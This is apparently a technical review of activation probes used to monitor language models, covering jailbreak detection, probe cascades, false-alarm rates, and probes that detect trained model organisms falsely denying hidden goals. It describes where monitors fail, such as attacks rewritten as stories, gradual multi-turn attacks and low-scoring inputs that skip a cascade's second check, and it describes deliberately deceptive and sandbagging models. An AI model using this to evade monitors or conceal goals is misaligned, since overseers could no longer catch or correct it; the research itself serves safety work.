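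The averaged linear probe missed nearly every long attack because harmless tokens diluted the signal. The attention probe, which has far more capacity, did almost as badly. Switching to sliding windows cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training data. Keeping the attention design and training it on long examples as well cut the share to 1.3%, so the original attention probe had enough capacity for long texts but had not learned to handle them. Training on long texts cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the training hardware's memory.

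The linear probe in the table's second row has the same kind of weights as the one in the first and no new parameters, but it replaces the overall average with an exponential moving average. At each token, the new average is half the token's own score and half the previous average, and the probe's final score is the highest value this average reaches. Missed jailbreaks fell from 70.5% to 3.0%, close to the attention probe's 2.4%. But the probe also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, too many for practical use. Its training may have worsened its results, since these linear probes probably shared the unsuitable settings that hurt the linear probe on the public datasets.

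Probes with a better design or long training data still missed many disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the sliding-window probe missed 42% of them, and the attention probe with long training data missed 36%. When attacks developed gradually over several turns, the sliding-window probe missed 26% and the attention probe missed 29%. The training data contained only 41 of these gradual conversations.

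Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic also ran into the problem of long texts, but kept the linear probe. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The test set included 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful replies. A linear probe that averaged over tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, a language model that needs about 0.6% of the monitored model's computation. When the probe used a moving average instead, it did better than a classifier that needs 2% of that computation.

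More capacity helped in this study. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which gave the monitor a whole transformer layer of its own. This monitor performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% of the monitored model's computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built smoothing into the probe's training. Their linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as it appears, including the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. The training loss therefore weights each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is its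 smoothed score. A token with z = 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with z = −4, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no effect on the loss.

They tested this probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chat conversations, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The rate rose when they removed the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers. The main comparisons don't include a nonlinear probe, so they don't show how much a higher-capacity probe would have improved the results.

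### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

A monitor that can identify the harmful part of a conversation can interrupt that part and let the rest proceed. Alfano and colleagues designed their cyber monitor for this purpose. It is a recurrent network with 349,697 parameters that carries 128 numbers from token to token and updates them, so each score can reflect earlier messages. They tested it on 6,282 conversations with AI agents, half of them longer than 19,000 tokens. A language model had split these conversations into passages and labelled each passage.

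The first two columns of results below give the AUROC for false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two give percentages at thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations.

| Probe | AUROC to 10%, passages | AUROC to 10%, conversations | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.884 | 0.950 | 93.1 | 10.8 |
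| Full attention between tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 | 95.5 | 16.0 |
| MLP on each token | 0.835 | 0.939 | 83.3 | 8.7 |
| Attention probe | 0.786 | 0.930 | 88.4 | 16.7 |

The four designs' scores differed by only 0.021 when detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. When finding the harmful passage, the recurrent probe's memory gave it a clear lead over the MLP. The attention probe did worse than the MLP, although it too can draw on earlier tokens. With 10,000 labelled training passages, the recurrent probe performed about as well as the MLP, and it pulled ahead as the number grew towards a million.

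The training labels mattered more than the probe's design. When the same recurrent network was trained with one label per conversation instead of one per passage, its score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score for whole conversations rose from 0.947 to 0.958. The comparison didn't include a linear probe, so it doesn't show how much of the performance requires a nonlinear one.

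### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC barely reflects performance at the very low false-alarm rates that operators need. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates below 0.1% can add at most 0.001 to this area, so a monitor that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.999. To avoid this problem, Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study used the area between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale.

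The choice of measure can change which detector ranks higher. On a set of single cybersecurity requests, the recurrent probe of Alfano and colleagues had a higher AUROC than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that read the text (0.962 against 0.953). When false-alarm rates were limited to 10%, the language model scored higher (0.893 against 0.867).

The cyber probes in the table also have different false-alarm rates. Full attention caught more harmful passages than the recurrent probe, but it also flagged about 50% more harmless ones. The F1 scores on WildGuardMix have a similar weakness. They use a threshold of 0.5 for every probe, so two probes with the same F1 may produce different numbers of false alarms.

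A probe's false-alarm rate can also change on new data, even at the same threshold. Alfano and colleagues set the recurrent probe's thresholds to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe then flagged 0.6% of harmless sessions from a public set of coding conversations, 6.9% of harmless conversations from actual deployments, and 19.3% of harmless conversations from the security company Gray Swan. The last figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points.

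Longer texts can also raise the false-positive rate, because they give a probe more chances to produce one high score. At the same threshold, the MultiMax probe for Gemini flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 7.8% of long ones. A low false-positive rate on short texts is therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor will interrupt someone working with a large codebase.

An operator who wants to block conversations automatically needs a false-alarm rate far below 5%, because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic. Most operators can reach such a rate only by choosing a threshold that misses more harmful requests or by adding a second check.

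### Cascades

A cascade adds this second check by running a slower classifier only on the conversations the probe flags. If the probe uses c₁ compute per conversation, the classifier uses c₂, and the probe flags a fraction f of conversations, the average compute per conversation is c₁ + f·c₂. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user.

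Cunningham and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested such a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The linear probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the system computed

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier system that ran one large classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software account for part of this saving. Compared with a more recent cascade that used a small language model as its first stage, the saving was about eightfold.

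Combining the probe's score with the text classifier's improved detection as well as reducing compute. On recorded attacks, their errors were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. Choosing the best weights on the test data probably inflated the result slightly, though equal weights did nearly as well.

Human testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the complete system. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The cascade without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding only one is too little evidence that the new system is harder to break. It does suggest that the large reduction in computation didn't make the system much weaker.

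The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, though these figures have large uncertainty.

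In a cascade, an attacker who reliably gets a low score from the probe never faces the stronger classifier. This is a reason to care about what the probe reads, even when the combined system performs well on recorded attacks.

### Detection where the behaviour is missing

High detection scores don't show that the model uses what a probe reads, and a missed detection is only weak evidence that the information is absent from the model's activations. The attention probe for Gemini missed 88% of long attacks, but a probe of the same design, trained on different data, found almost all of them in the same model's activations.

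Linear probes can detect harmful content in base models, which predict text and have not had the later training that produces a chat assistant. On two that Oldfield and colleagues tested, Qwen3 30B base and Llama 3.2 3B, the probes had F1 scores of 85.5 and 83.2, within five points of the score on Gemma, which has had that training. A base model might use information about harm to predict how a text continues, but it has little refusal behaviour for that information to control.

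The cyber monitor for Beam is similar. Other models produced some of its conversations, and Alfano and colleagues ran the recorded text through Beam to get the activations. When the probe flags harmful assistance in one of these conversations, Beam has only read that assistance, so the score can't reflect a choice by Beam to provide it.

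## Do harm probes read wording, a judgement of harm or the plan to refuse?

What a harm probe detects depends mainly on which token it reads and which examples it was trained on. At the end of a request, the probes in current studies mostly track how harmful the request looks, which a text classifier can often do too. Just before the reply, many probes track whether the model is about to refuse. So far, increasing probe capacity has not changed either result much.

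### Why accuracy can't tell a judgement from a plan

Mishra and colleagues compared these two positions in 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. A chat model receives each request inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's text ends and the reply begins. The model produces the first word of its reply from the last template token, so the activation at that token must determine how the reply opens.

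On ordinary test data, the median model refused 94% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. A score that is 1 when a model with these rates refuses and 0 otherwise would have an AUROC of (0.94 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.965, based only on the model's decision. Every activation-based monitor in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on these data, and a classifier that only counts words had 0.96 to 0.98. A high AUROC on these data therefore doesn't show whether a monitor reads the wording, a judgement of harm or the plan to refuse.

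The monitor at the centre of the study is Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 after reporting that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. For each layer, it stores μ⁺, the mean activation of the harmful training requests, and μ⁻, the mean activation of the harmless ones. It then computes

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

where h is the new request's activation at the chosen token in that layer. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Latent Guard flags a request when the score is zero or higher, meaning that h is on average at least as well aligned with the harmful mean as with the harmless one. At a single layer, this is a linear probe with fixed weights, divided by the length of h. Because the original recipe uses harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones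 that it answered, the two means differ in both harm and refusal.

Mishra and colleagues applied 19 methods at both tokens, which gives 38 readers. The methods include versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, MLP probes with one hidden layer, and four scores designed to measure refusal.

### Using disagreements between models

A request has the same harm label for every model, but one model may refuse it while another answers. If a probe's score reflects only a judgement of harm, it shouldn't predict which models refuse a request once we control for the harm label and for how readily models in general refuse that request. Mishra and colleagues measure this general readiness by consensus, the share of the other models that refuse the request. They used 1,048 requests, 410 of them harmful, from sources not in the training data. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful requests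 and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones, so the models disagreed on many requests.

One test is a regression that predicts a model's refusals:

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β_h·(harm label) + β_s·(score) + β_C·(consensus)

An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of refusal by e^β_s, with harm and consensus held fixed. A positive β_s doesn't prove that the score reflects the model's plan to refuse. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't use the model's activations, had a β_s of 0.64 on one set of prompts, twice that of Latent Guard at the end of the instruction. Consensus measures how many models refuse but not how close the others came to refusing, so any score that tracks this closeness gets a positive coefficient.

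Another test compares only requests with the same harm label and the same consensus. It measures how often a request the model refused scores higher than one it answered. A value of 0.5 means the score predicts this model's refusals no better than chance among these matched requests.

The main test compares two models, A and B, through what Mishra and colleagues call the symmetric disagreement statistic:

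1. Keep only the requests that exactly one of the two models refused. On these, A refused whatever B answered, and the reverse.
2. Let π_AB be the chance that A's score is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered. Let π_BA be the same chance for B's score and B's refusals.
3. Suppose that both models have the same score. Then π_AB is the chance that a request A refused outscores one B refused, and π_BA is the chance of the opposite. With ties counted as half, the two add up to 1.
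4. Define Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1. It is exactly 0 for a shared score and 1 if each model's score perfectly separates its own refusals from its answers.

Here is a small case with five requests on which A and B disagree:

| Request | Which model refused | Shared score | Separate score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | B | 0.2 | 0.5 |

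There are six ways to pair a request that A refused with one that B refused. With the shared score, A's request scores higher in four pairs and B's in two. So π_AB = 4/6, π_BA = 2/6, and Π = 4/6 + 2/6 − 1 = 0. A's refusals outnumber B's, but this doesn't affect Π because both chances come from the same six pairs. Suppose instead that A keeps the shared score and B has the separate one. B's score ranks B's request higher in five of the six pairs, so Π = 4/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.5.

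To find what Π a pure readout of the plan to refuse would have, Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that each model's reply begins with a typical refusal opener such as "Sorry". This probability had a Π of 0.45 on the 1,048 requests and 0.49 on a second set. Π falls short of 1 partly because the refusal labels come from the full reply, which may not match its opening. The labels are also rough, since a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. Two models had mostly wrong labels on the requests where they disagreed with other models, so the reported medians exclude them and cover 78 pairs of models.

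If all the models share part of the plan to refuse, none of the three tests can distinguish a score that reads that part from one that reads a judgement of harm. Each pair of models disagreed on 115 to 317 requests, so their plans were far from identical, but they could still have a large part in common.

### What the score tracks at each position

The table shows the median results for Latent Guard on the 1,048 requests.

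| Measure | End of instruction | Just before reply |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the model's refusals, harmful requests | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same at fixed consensus | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for the model's refusals, harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| The same at fixed consensus | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Change in the odds of refusal per standard deviation, harm and consensus fixed | ×1.15 | ×4.9 |
| Disagreement statistic Π | 0.04 | 0.23 |

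The first row's result at the end of the instruction does not by itself show that the score contains the model's decision. A word-counting classifier trained on the same 200 requests, without access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.62 on the same measure. Any model is more likely to refuse requests that look worse, and most of the score's link to the particular model disappears once consensus is held fixed.

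The separation is least complete on harmless requests. In six of the 15 models, scores were still higher for the harmless requests that the model refused. This is a weakness in a monitor, which would be most useful if it gave low scores to harmless requests even when the model refused them by mistake.

At the last template token, just before the reply, the probe's score closely tracks whether the model refuses. In the first 40% of the layers, however, the score at this token depends on refusal about as little as the score at the end of the instruction does. The dependence starts to rise between 40% and 50% of the model's depth.

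This pattern isn't specific to Latent Guard. On the second set of prompts, all 19 readers, including the four designed to measure refusal, had a Π between 0.05 and 0.15 at the end of the instruction. Those four reached 0.44 to 0.48 just before the reply. So none of these methods could find much of the decision at the end of the instruction.

### Why a reader of the plan can beat the model's refusals

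The second set contains 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded to suggest the wrong label. The median model refused 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The thresholds gave each reader the same false-alarm rate as the model.

At the end of the instruction, Latent Guard caught a median of 23% of harmful requests, while the models refused a median of 32%. Just before the reply, it caught a median of 44%, outperforming refusal on 12 of the 15 models and doing clearly worse on none. The median gain over refusal for a single model was 7.4 percentage points, less than the gap between the 44% and 32% medians.

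A reader can only gain by flagging harmful requests that the model answered, and it loses whenever it misses one that the model refused. With the median rates, the gain is roughly

0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06 ≈ 0.10

because the reader flagged 18% of the harmful requests that models answered and missed 6% of those they refused. However, "answered" here often means that the reply contained no phrase from the list. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help or refused in different words. Much of the reader's advantage is therefore over the phrase list, and not over the model's actual behaviour. It isn't all of it, though. Among 12 sampled replies to requests that Latent Guard had flagged, three or four opened with full compliance.

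Results with more training data support the same conclusion. A linear probe applied just before the reply and trained on 100 examples per class caught 8.2 points more than the refusals did and had a Π of 0.25. With 2,000 examples per class, it caught 2.5 points fewer and its Π fell to 0.12. The extra harm labels seem to have moved the probe away from the refusal signal that made it useful, whereas they should have increased the gain if it had come from a judgement of harm. Overfitting to the training collection could also have contributed to the drop.

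Across the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusals by 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. Position explains part of this difference, and the correlation between Π and the gain is weaker within each position. Reading the plan to refuse is not enough by itself, because the probability of a refusal opener had the highest Π but caught only 31% of harmful requests. The successful readers probably do better because they also catch near-refusals.

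An operator can use such a reader as an early estimate of whether the model will refuse, but not as an independent check.

### Could a text classifier do the same?

At the end of the instruction, the probes seem to read a judgement of the request, but the text alone may be enough to make that judgement, without the monitored model. To test this, Mishra and colleagues trained three text classifiers on the same examples as the probes. One uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives rare ones more weight. The other two use a sentence embedding, a vector that a separate small model computes to summarise a text's meaning. The next table shows median results on the reworded requests after training on 2,000 examples per class. Llama Guard 3 was not trained on these examples.

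| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| MLP probe | activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF classifier | text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on embedding | text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| MLP on embedding | text | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.811 | 39.5% |

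The linear probe beat the TF-IDF classifier in 14 of the 15 models, so it used more than word counts. But the linear and MLP probes performed about as well as the linear and MLP classifiers on embeddings, respectively. The chat models' activations therefore gave these probes little information about harm beyond what the embeddings provided, even though the chat models are far larger than the embedding model.

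Requests wrapped in a persuasive justification were an exception. On these, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and clearly higher in all 15 models. The advantage appeared only with 2,000 examples per class.

The requests' text contains enough evidence for much better detection than any of these methods achieved. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, judged each request against a written definition of harm, without reading the monitored model's activations. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate.

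### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

Some probes read little more than phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but simple word-count classifiers mostly exceeded 95%. Probes trained on one harmful collection, BeaverTailsEval, detected only 12% to 43% of the requests in another, AdvBench.

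They then replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these innocent requests. After a language model rephrased them in a different form, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%, so the form of the sentence was evidently a large part of the signal.

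The monitored models did better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether requests were harmful, with 96.5% to 100% accuracy on ordinary collections, including AdvBench. So a probe's failure on a new collection shows that its weights pick out something other than harm, not that the model can't recognise the harm. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to classify the innocent rewrites, so we don't know whether the models would have done better than the probes on those.

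### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a stricter test, using pairs of requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained the probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of the usual kind, setting the probes' weights from the difference between the two class means. Across five models, AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

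Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. This can happen if the score is the sum of a contribution from topic and one from intent. Suppose malware as a topic contributes 5 points, fraud contributes 3, and a harmful aim adds 1. The harmful request then scores higher in each pair. But legitimate malware analysis scores 5 and harmful fraud scores 4, so no single threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones. At the thresholds set on ordinary data, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

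These probes also read more than word counts. TF-IDF classifiers with the same training had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on ordinary data but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, which is close to chance. A plan to refuse probably doesn't explain all of the scores, since other developers had altered two of the five models to suppress refusals. The probes may be reading a general sense that a topic is risky, with a weaker trace of what the user wants to do.

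The activations contained the information needed to separate the pairs. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the activations from some pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 across the three models. TF-IDF classifiers trained the same way reached about 0.955, so much of the distinction was visible in the words. In a further test, activations added nothing measurable to a text classifier's prediction.

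Better training data helped even when it included none of the pairs. One linear method, which was trained on 3,008 requests in 43 categories and corrected for correlations between coordinates, had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. It also read the activations differently, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Its false-alarm rate on the 70 pairs was still 16% to 26%.

Schwarz wrote the pairs with the help of language models and labelled them alone. A language model that reviewed them agreed with 94% of the individual labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form of request. Some of the remaining differences between the two halves of a pair may therefore be stylistic.

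### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Mishra and colleagues changed one or two words in each of 236 ordinary instructions to make them sound violent or criminal. One asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the instruction but not just before the reply. Gemma-3-12B refused it because of the word "murder", and Latent Guard flagged it just before the reply but not at the end of the instruction. The score thus responded to the alarming word at the end of Llama's instruction and matched Gemma's mistaken refusal just before the reply.

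Probes can learn to tolerate such words. With the threshold set only on these alarming requests, a linear probe at the end of the instruction caught a share of harmful requests 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. An embedding classifier with the same training gained only 3 points, so the activations did help in this case. But at that threshold the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused only 4% of them.

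*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found a similar limit in probes trained on XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. One safe request is about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. On types of request left out of training, linear probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, whose harmless requests also sound dangerous but come from a different source, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640.

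At their default thresholds, the probes flagged these shares of new requests:

| Type of request | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59% to 81% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

The labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so some apparent errors may reflect debatable labels.

Tsatsos also applied the probes, unchanged, to chat models trained from the same base models. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. The signal probably predates chat training, as with the base models that Oldfield and colleagues tested. This fits the finding that models represent a judgement of harm at the end of a request, and that this judgement is mostly independent of their refusals.

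A probe that rarely flags one set of harmless requests that sound alarming can still flag many in another. Schwarz's probes had false-alarm rates of at most 1.2% on the safe requests in XSTest, compared with 40% to 80% for the probes of Wang and colleagues. But Schwarz's probes flagged most of the harmless requests in the same-topic pairs.

### Did more capacity change what the probes read?

Mishra and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes on the same layer and the same examples, so the comparison between them is unusually direct. The gains below are percentage-point differences from the model's refusals.

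| Position | Examples per class | Π, linear | Π, MLP | Gain, linear | Gain, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of instruction | 500 | 0.095 | 0.088 | +0.6 | −6.4 |
| End of instruction | 2,000 | 0.087 | 0.092 | −2.0 | +2.2 |
| Just before reply | 500 | 0.183 | 0.173 | +3.2 | −4.5 |
| Just before reply | 2,000 | 0.120 | 0.119 | −2.5 | −8.3 |

The linear and MLP probes differed in Π by at most 0.01, well within the margin of error. Moving the probe to a different token or adding training data changed Π more than adding a hidden layer did. The MLP probe had no consistent advantage in detection. It did better than the linear probe in one of the four rows, and on text embeddings, too, an MLP caught slightly more than a linear classifier.

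An equal Π doesn't mean that the probes compute the same thing. Both could be equally independent of refusal while relying on different properties of the request. But evidence on wording doesn't favour the larger probes either:

- On Schwarz's 70 pairs, MLP probes trained on the usual data had lower AUROCs than logistic regression in all five models, by 0.017 to 0.041. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did worse still. With 200 training examples, the nonlinear probes had little from which to learn a subtler distinction.
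- Wang and colleagues tested an MLP with 100 hidden units alongside two linear probes on one model. All three were 99% accurate on familiar data, and all three correctly passed only about 23% to 30% of the innocent rewrites. The MLP did somewhat better once the sentences had a different form, with 90.2% correct compared with 82.7% for a linear probe.

Attention probes can use more tokens, so they might behave differently. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared a linear probe on the last token of the request with an attention probe on the whole input, including the template. Both used thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary requests. Among the least explicit harmful requests, the linear probe caught 67% of those the model refused and 21% of those it answered. The attention probe caught 71% and 22%. Both therefore caught refused requests about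 3.2 times as often as answered ones.

The attention probe did better on requests that stated the same aims plainly. Of the ones the model still answered, it caught 68% and the linear probe caught 35%. The attention probe had both a wider input span and more capacity, so either could explain the difference. According to Karne, the model and its monitors tend to miss the same requests because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Mishra and colleagues think this explains the shared misses well for probes applied at the end of the instruction, where scores are mostly independent of refusal. For probes applied just before the reply, they attribute the shared misses to the probe reading the model's decision about whether to refuse.

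None of these comparisons covers the most powerful probe designs. Mishra and colleagues did not test attention probes, probes that pool many tokens or probes that combine several positions. All 38 of their probes could therefore have missed a judgement of harm that is spread across the request.

### Independence from refusal isn't the same as disuse

A model can use what a probe reads even when Π is 0. Suppose two models compute the same estimate of harm, and each then adds its own bias for certain topics before deciding whether to refuse. A probe that reads the shared estimate has a Π of exactly 0, because the models differ only in their biases. But raising the estimate inside either model would make that model refuse more often, so both models use the estimate.

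The comparison with text classifiers has a similar limit. A model normally has to judge a user's request from the text, so a text classifier with enough training might reproduce that judgement. The probe is then less useful to an operator who already has a good text classifier, but the model may still rely on the judgement when it refuses. A probe can detect something that every text classifier must miss only when the model's state differs while the visible text is identical.

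A high Π also does not prove that the model uses the feature the probe reads. A probe whose score follows the model's refusals might read the signal that causes them, or a by-product of a decision the model has already made elsewhere. None of the tests described here can distinguish these cases, because they all record the monitored model's activations without changing them.

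## Can a probe read a model's state when the text gives no clue?

In some cases it can. Probes can often detect that a model is falsely denying a hidden goal, even when another model gives the same denial truthfully. The evidence comes from models that researchers trained to hide something, and little of it concerns harmful requests.

### Holding the text fixed

A text classifier gives identical texts identical scores. If the same texts count as positive examples for one model and as negative examples for another, every text classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe that does better must be using something other than the text.

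This test only works if the activations differ while the text the monitor sees stays the same. Apart from rounding errors, a transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it has processed. The difference must therefore come from different weights or from tokens the monitor can't see, such as a private instruction or the model's own reasoning. If an operator runs a single model and sees every token, the text and the weights determine the activations, but a probe can still help because a text classifier has no information about how this model processes the text.

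*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, describes a model the group trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. When a monitor asks about this goal, the model convincingly denies having it unless it receives a password. An ordinary model would deny the goal too, so the denials alone may give a text monitor no evidence, even though the two models' weights could differ.

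### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. In half of them, the assistant's last reply contains a statement the model should believe is false. Earlier text or common knowledge shows that the statement is false, so the training data contains textual evidence.

About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. The assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. The reply is false if it is "no" after a true answer or "yes" after a false one. As in the toy example with two signs, neither the first answer nor the reply is enough on its own to determine the label.

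The probes were then tested on eight model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. All eight are versions of Qwen3.6 27B that pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked, and the transcript doesn't show whether the denial is true. Seven come from *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to steer business customers who ask about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider.

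In the most direct test, two model organisms each deny having a particular goal, but only one of them is lying. The researchers describe the transcripts as structurally identical once the models' written reasoning is removed. The axial probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The denials may still have differed slightly in wording, which could explain the separation. Running one fixed transcript through both models would rule this out.

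Hollinsworth and colleagues report that test only for the axial probe. They ran all four probes on a related test, which compares each organism's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of the other organisms' goals. They again removed the reasoning, then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the transcript's scores with the reply "Yes" and with the reply "No". The table gives AUROCs. The linear and MLP columns are averages of separate probes on six layers.

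| Hidden behaviour | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
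| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Answers English maths questions badly | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Capacity made almost no difference to the medians. The linear probes' success also suggests that the model itself compares the reply with its earlier denial. If the activation were simply the sum of one vector for whether the denial was true and another for "Yes" or "No", changing the reply would change a linear probe's raw score by the same amount for true and false denials, so the difference could not distinguish the two. The logistic function applied before the subtraction weakens this argument somewhat, but a linear probe in that case would still have learned little from the balanced follow-up transcripts in FIBS.

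The self-report column uses the model's probability of answering "No" rather than "Yes" to the question about truthfulness, with no probe involved. It does about as well as the probes. So the model's output probabilities also differ between true and false denials, even though the organism's visible answers deny the goal.

The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but at a usable threshold it missed many false denials. With a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, it caught a median of 40% of them, ranging from 5% for the maths organism to 94% for Bird Labs.

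### A hidden belief or a trace of the training?

The organisms' extra training could have changed their activations in ways unrelated to belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models. The researchers averaged the differences between each organism's activations and its original model's on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this average to an organism's activations made it write text resembling its training data. For instance, it made a model trained on risky financial advice answer a request for a joke with stock tips. A probe could therefore separate two organisms using traces of their training rather than their beliefs.

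The probes learned from falsehood labels, not from labels for each organism, so they would detect the trace of one organism's training only if that trace resembled a falsehood. That could happen if training a model to conceal something made all of its activations look slightly deceptive. The comparisons in the table rule out this simple version, because both kinds of denial come from the same weights. However, the questions differ in topic, and the Bird Labs organism's training included many denials about Bird Labs, so the probe might be responding to a topic familiar from training.

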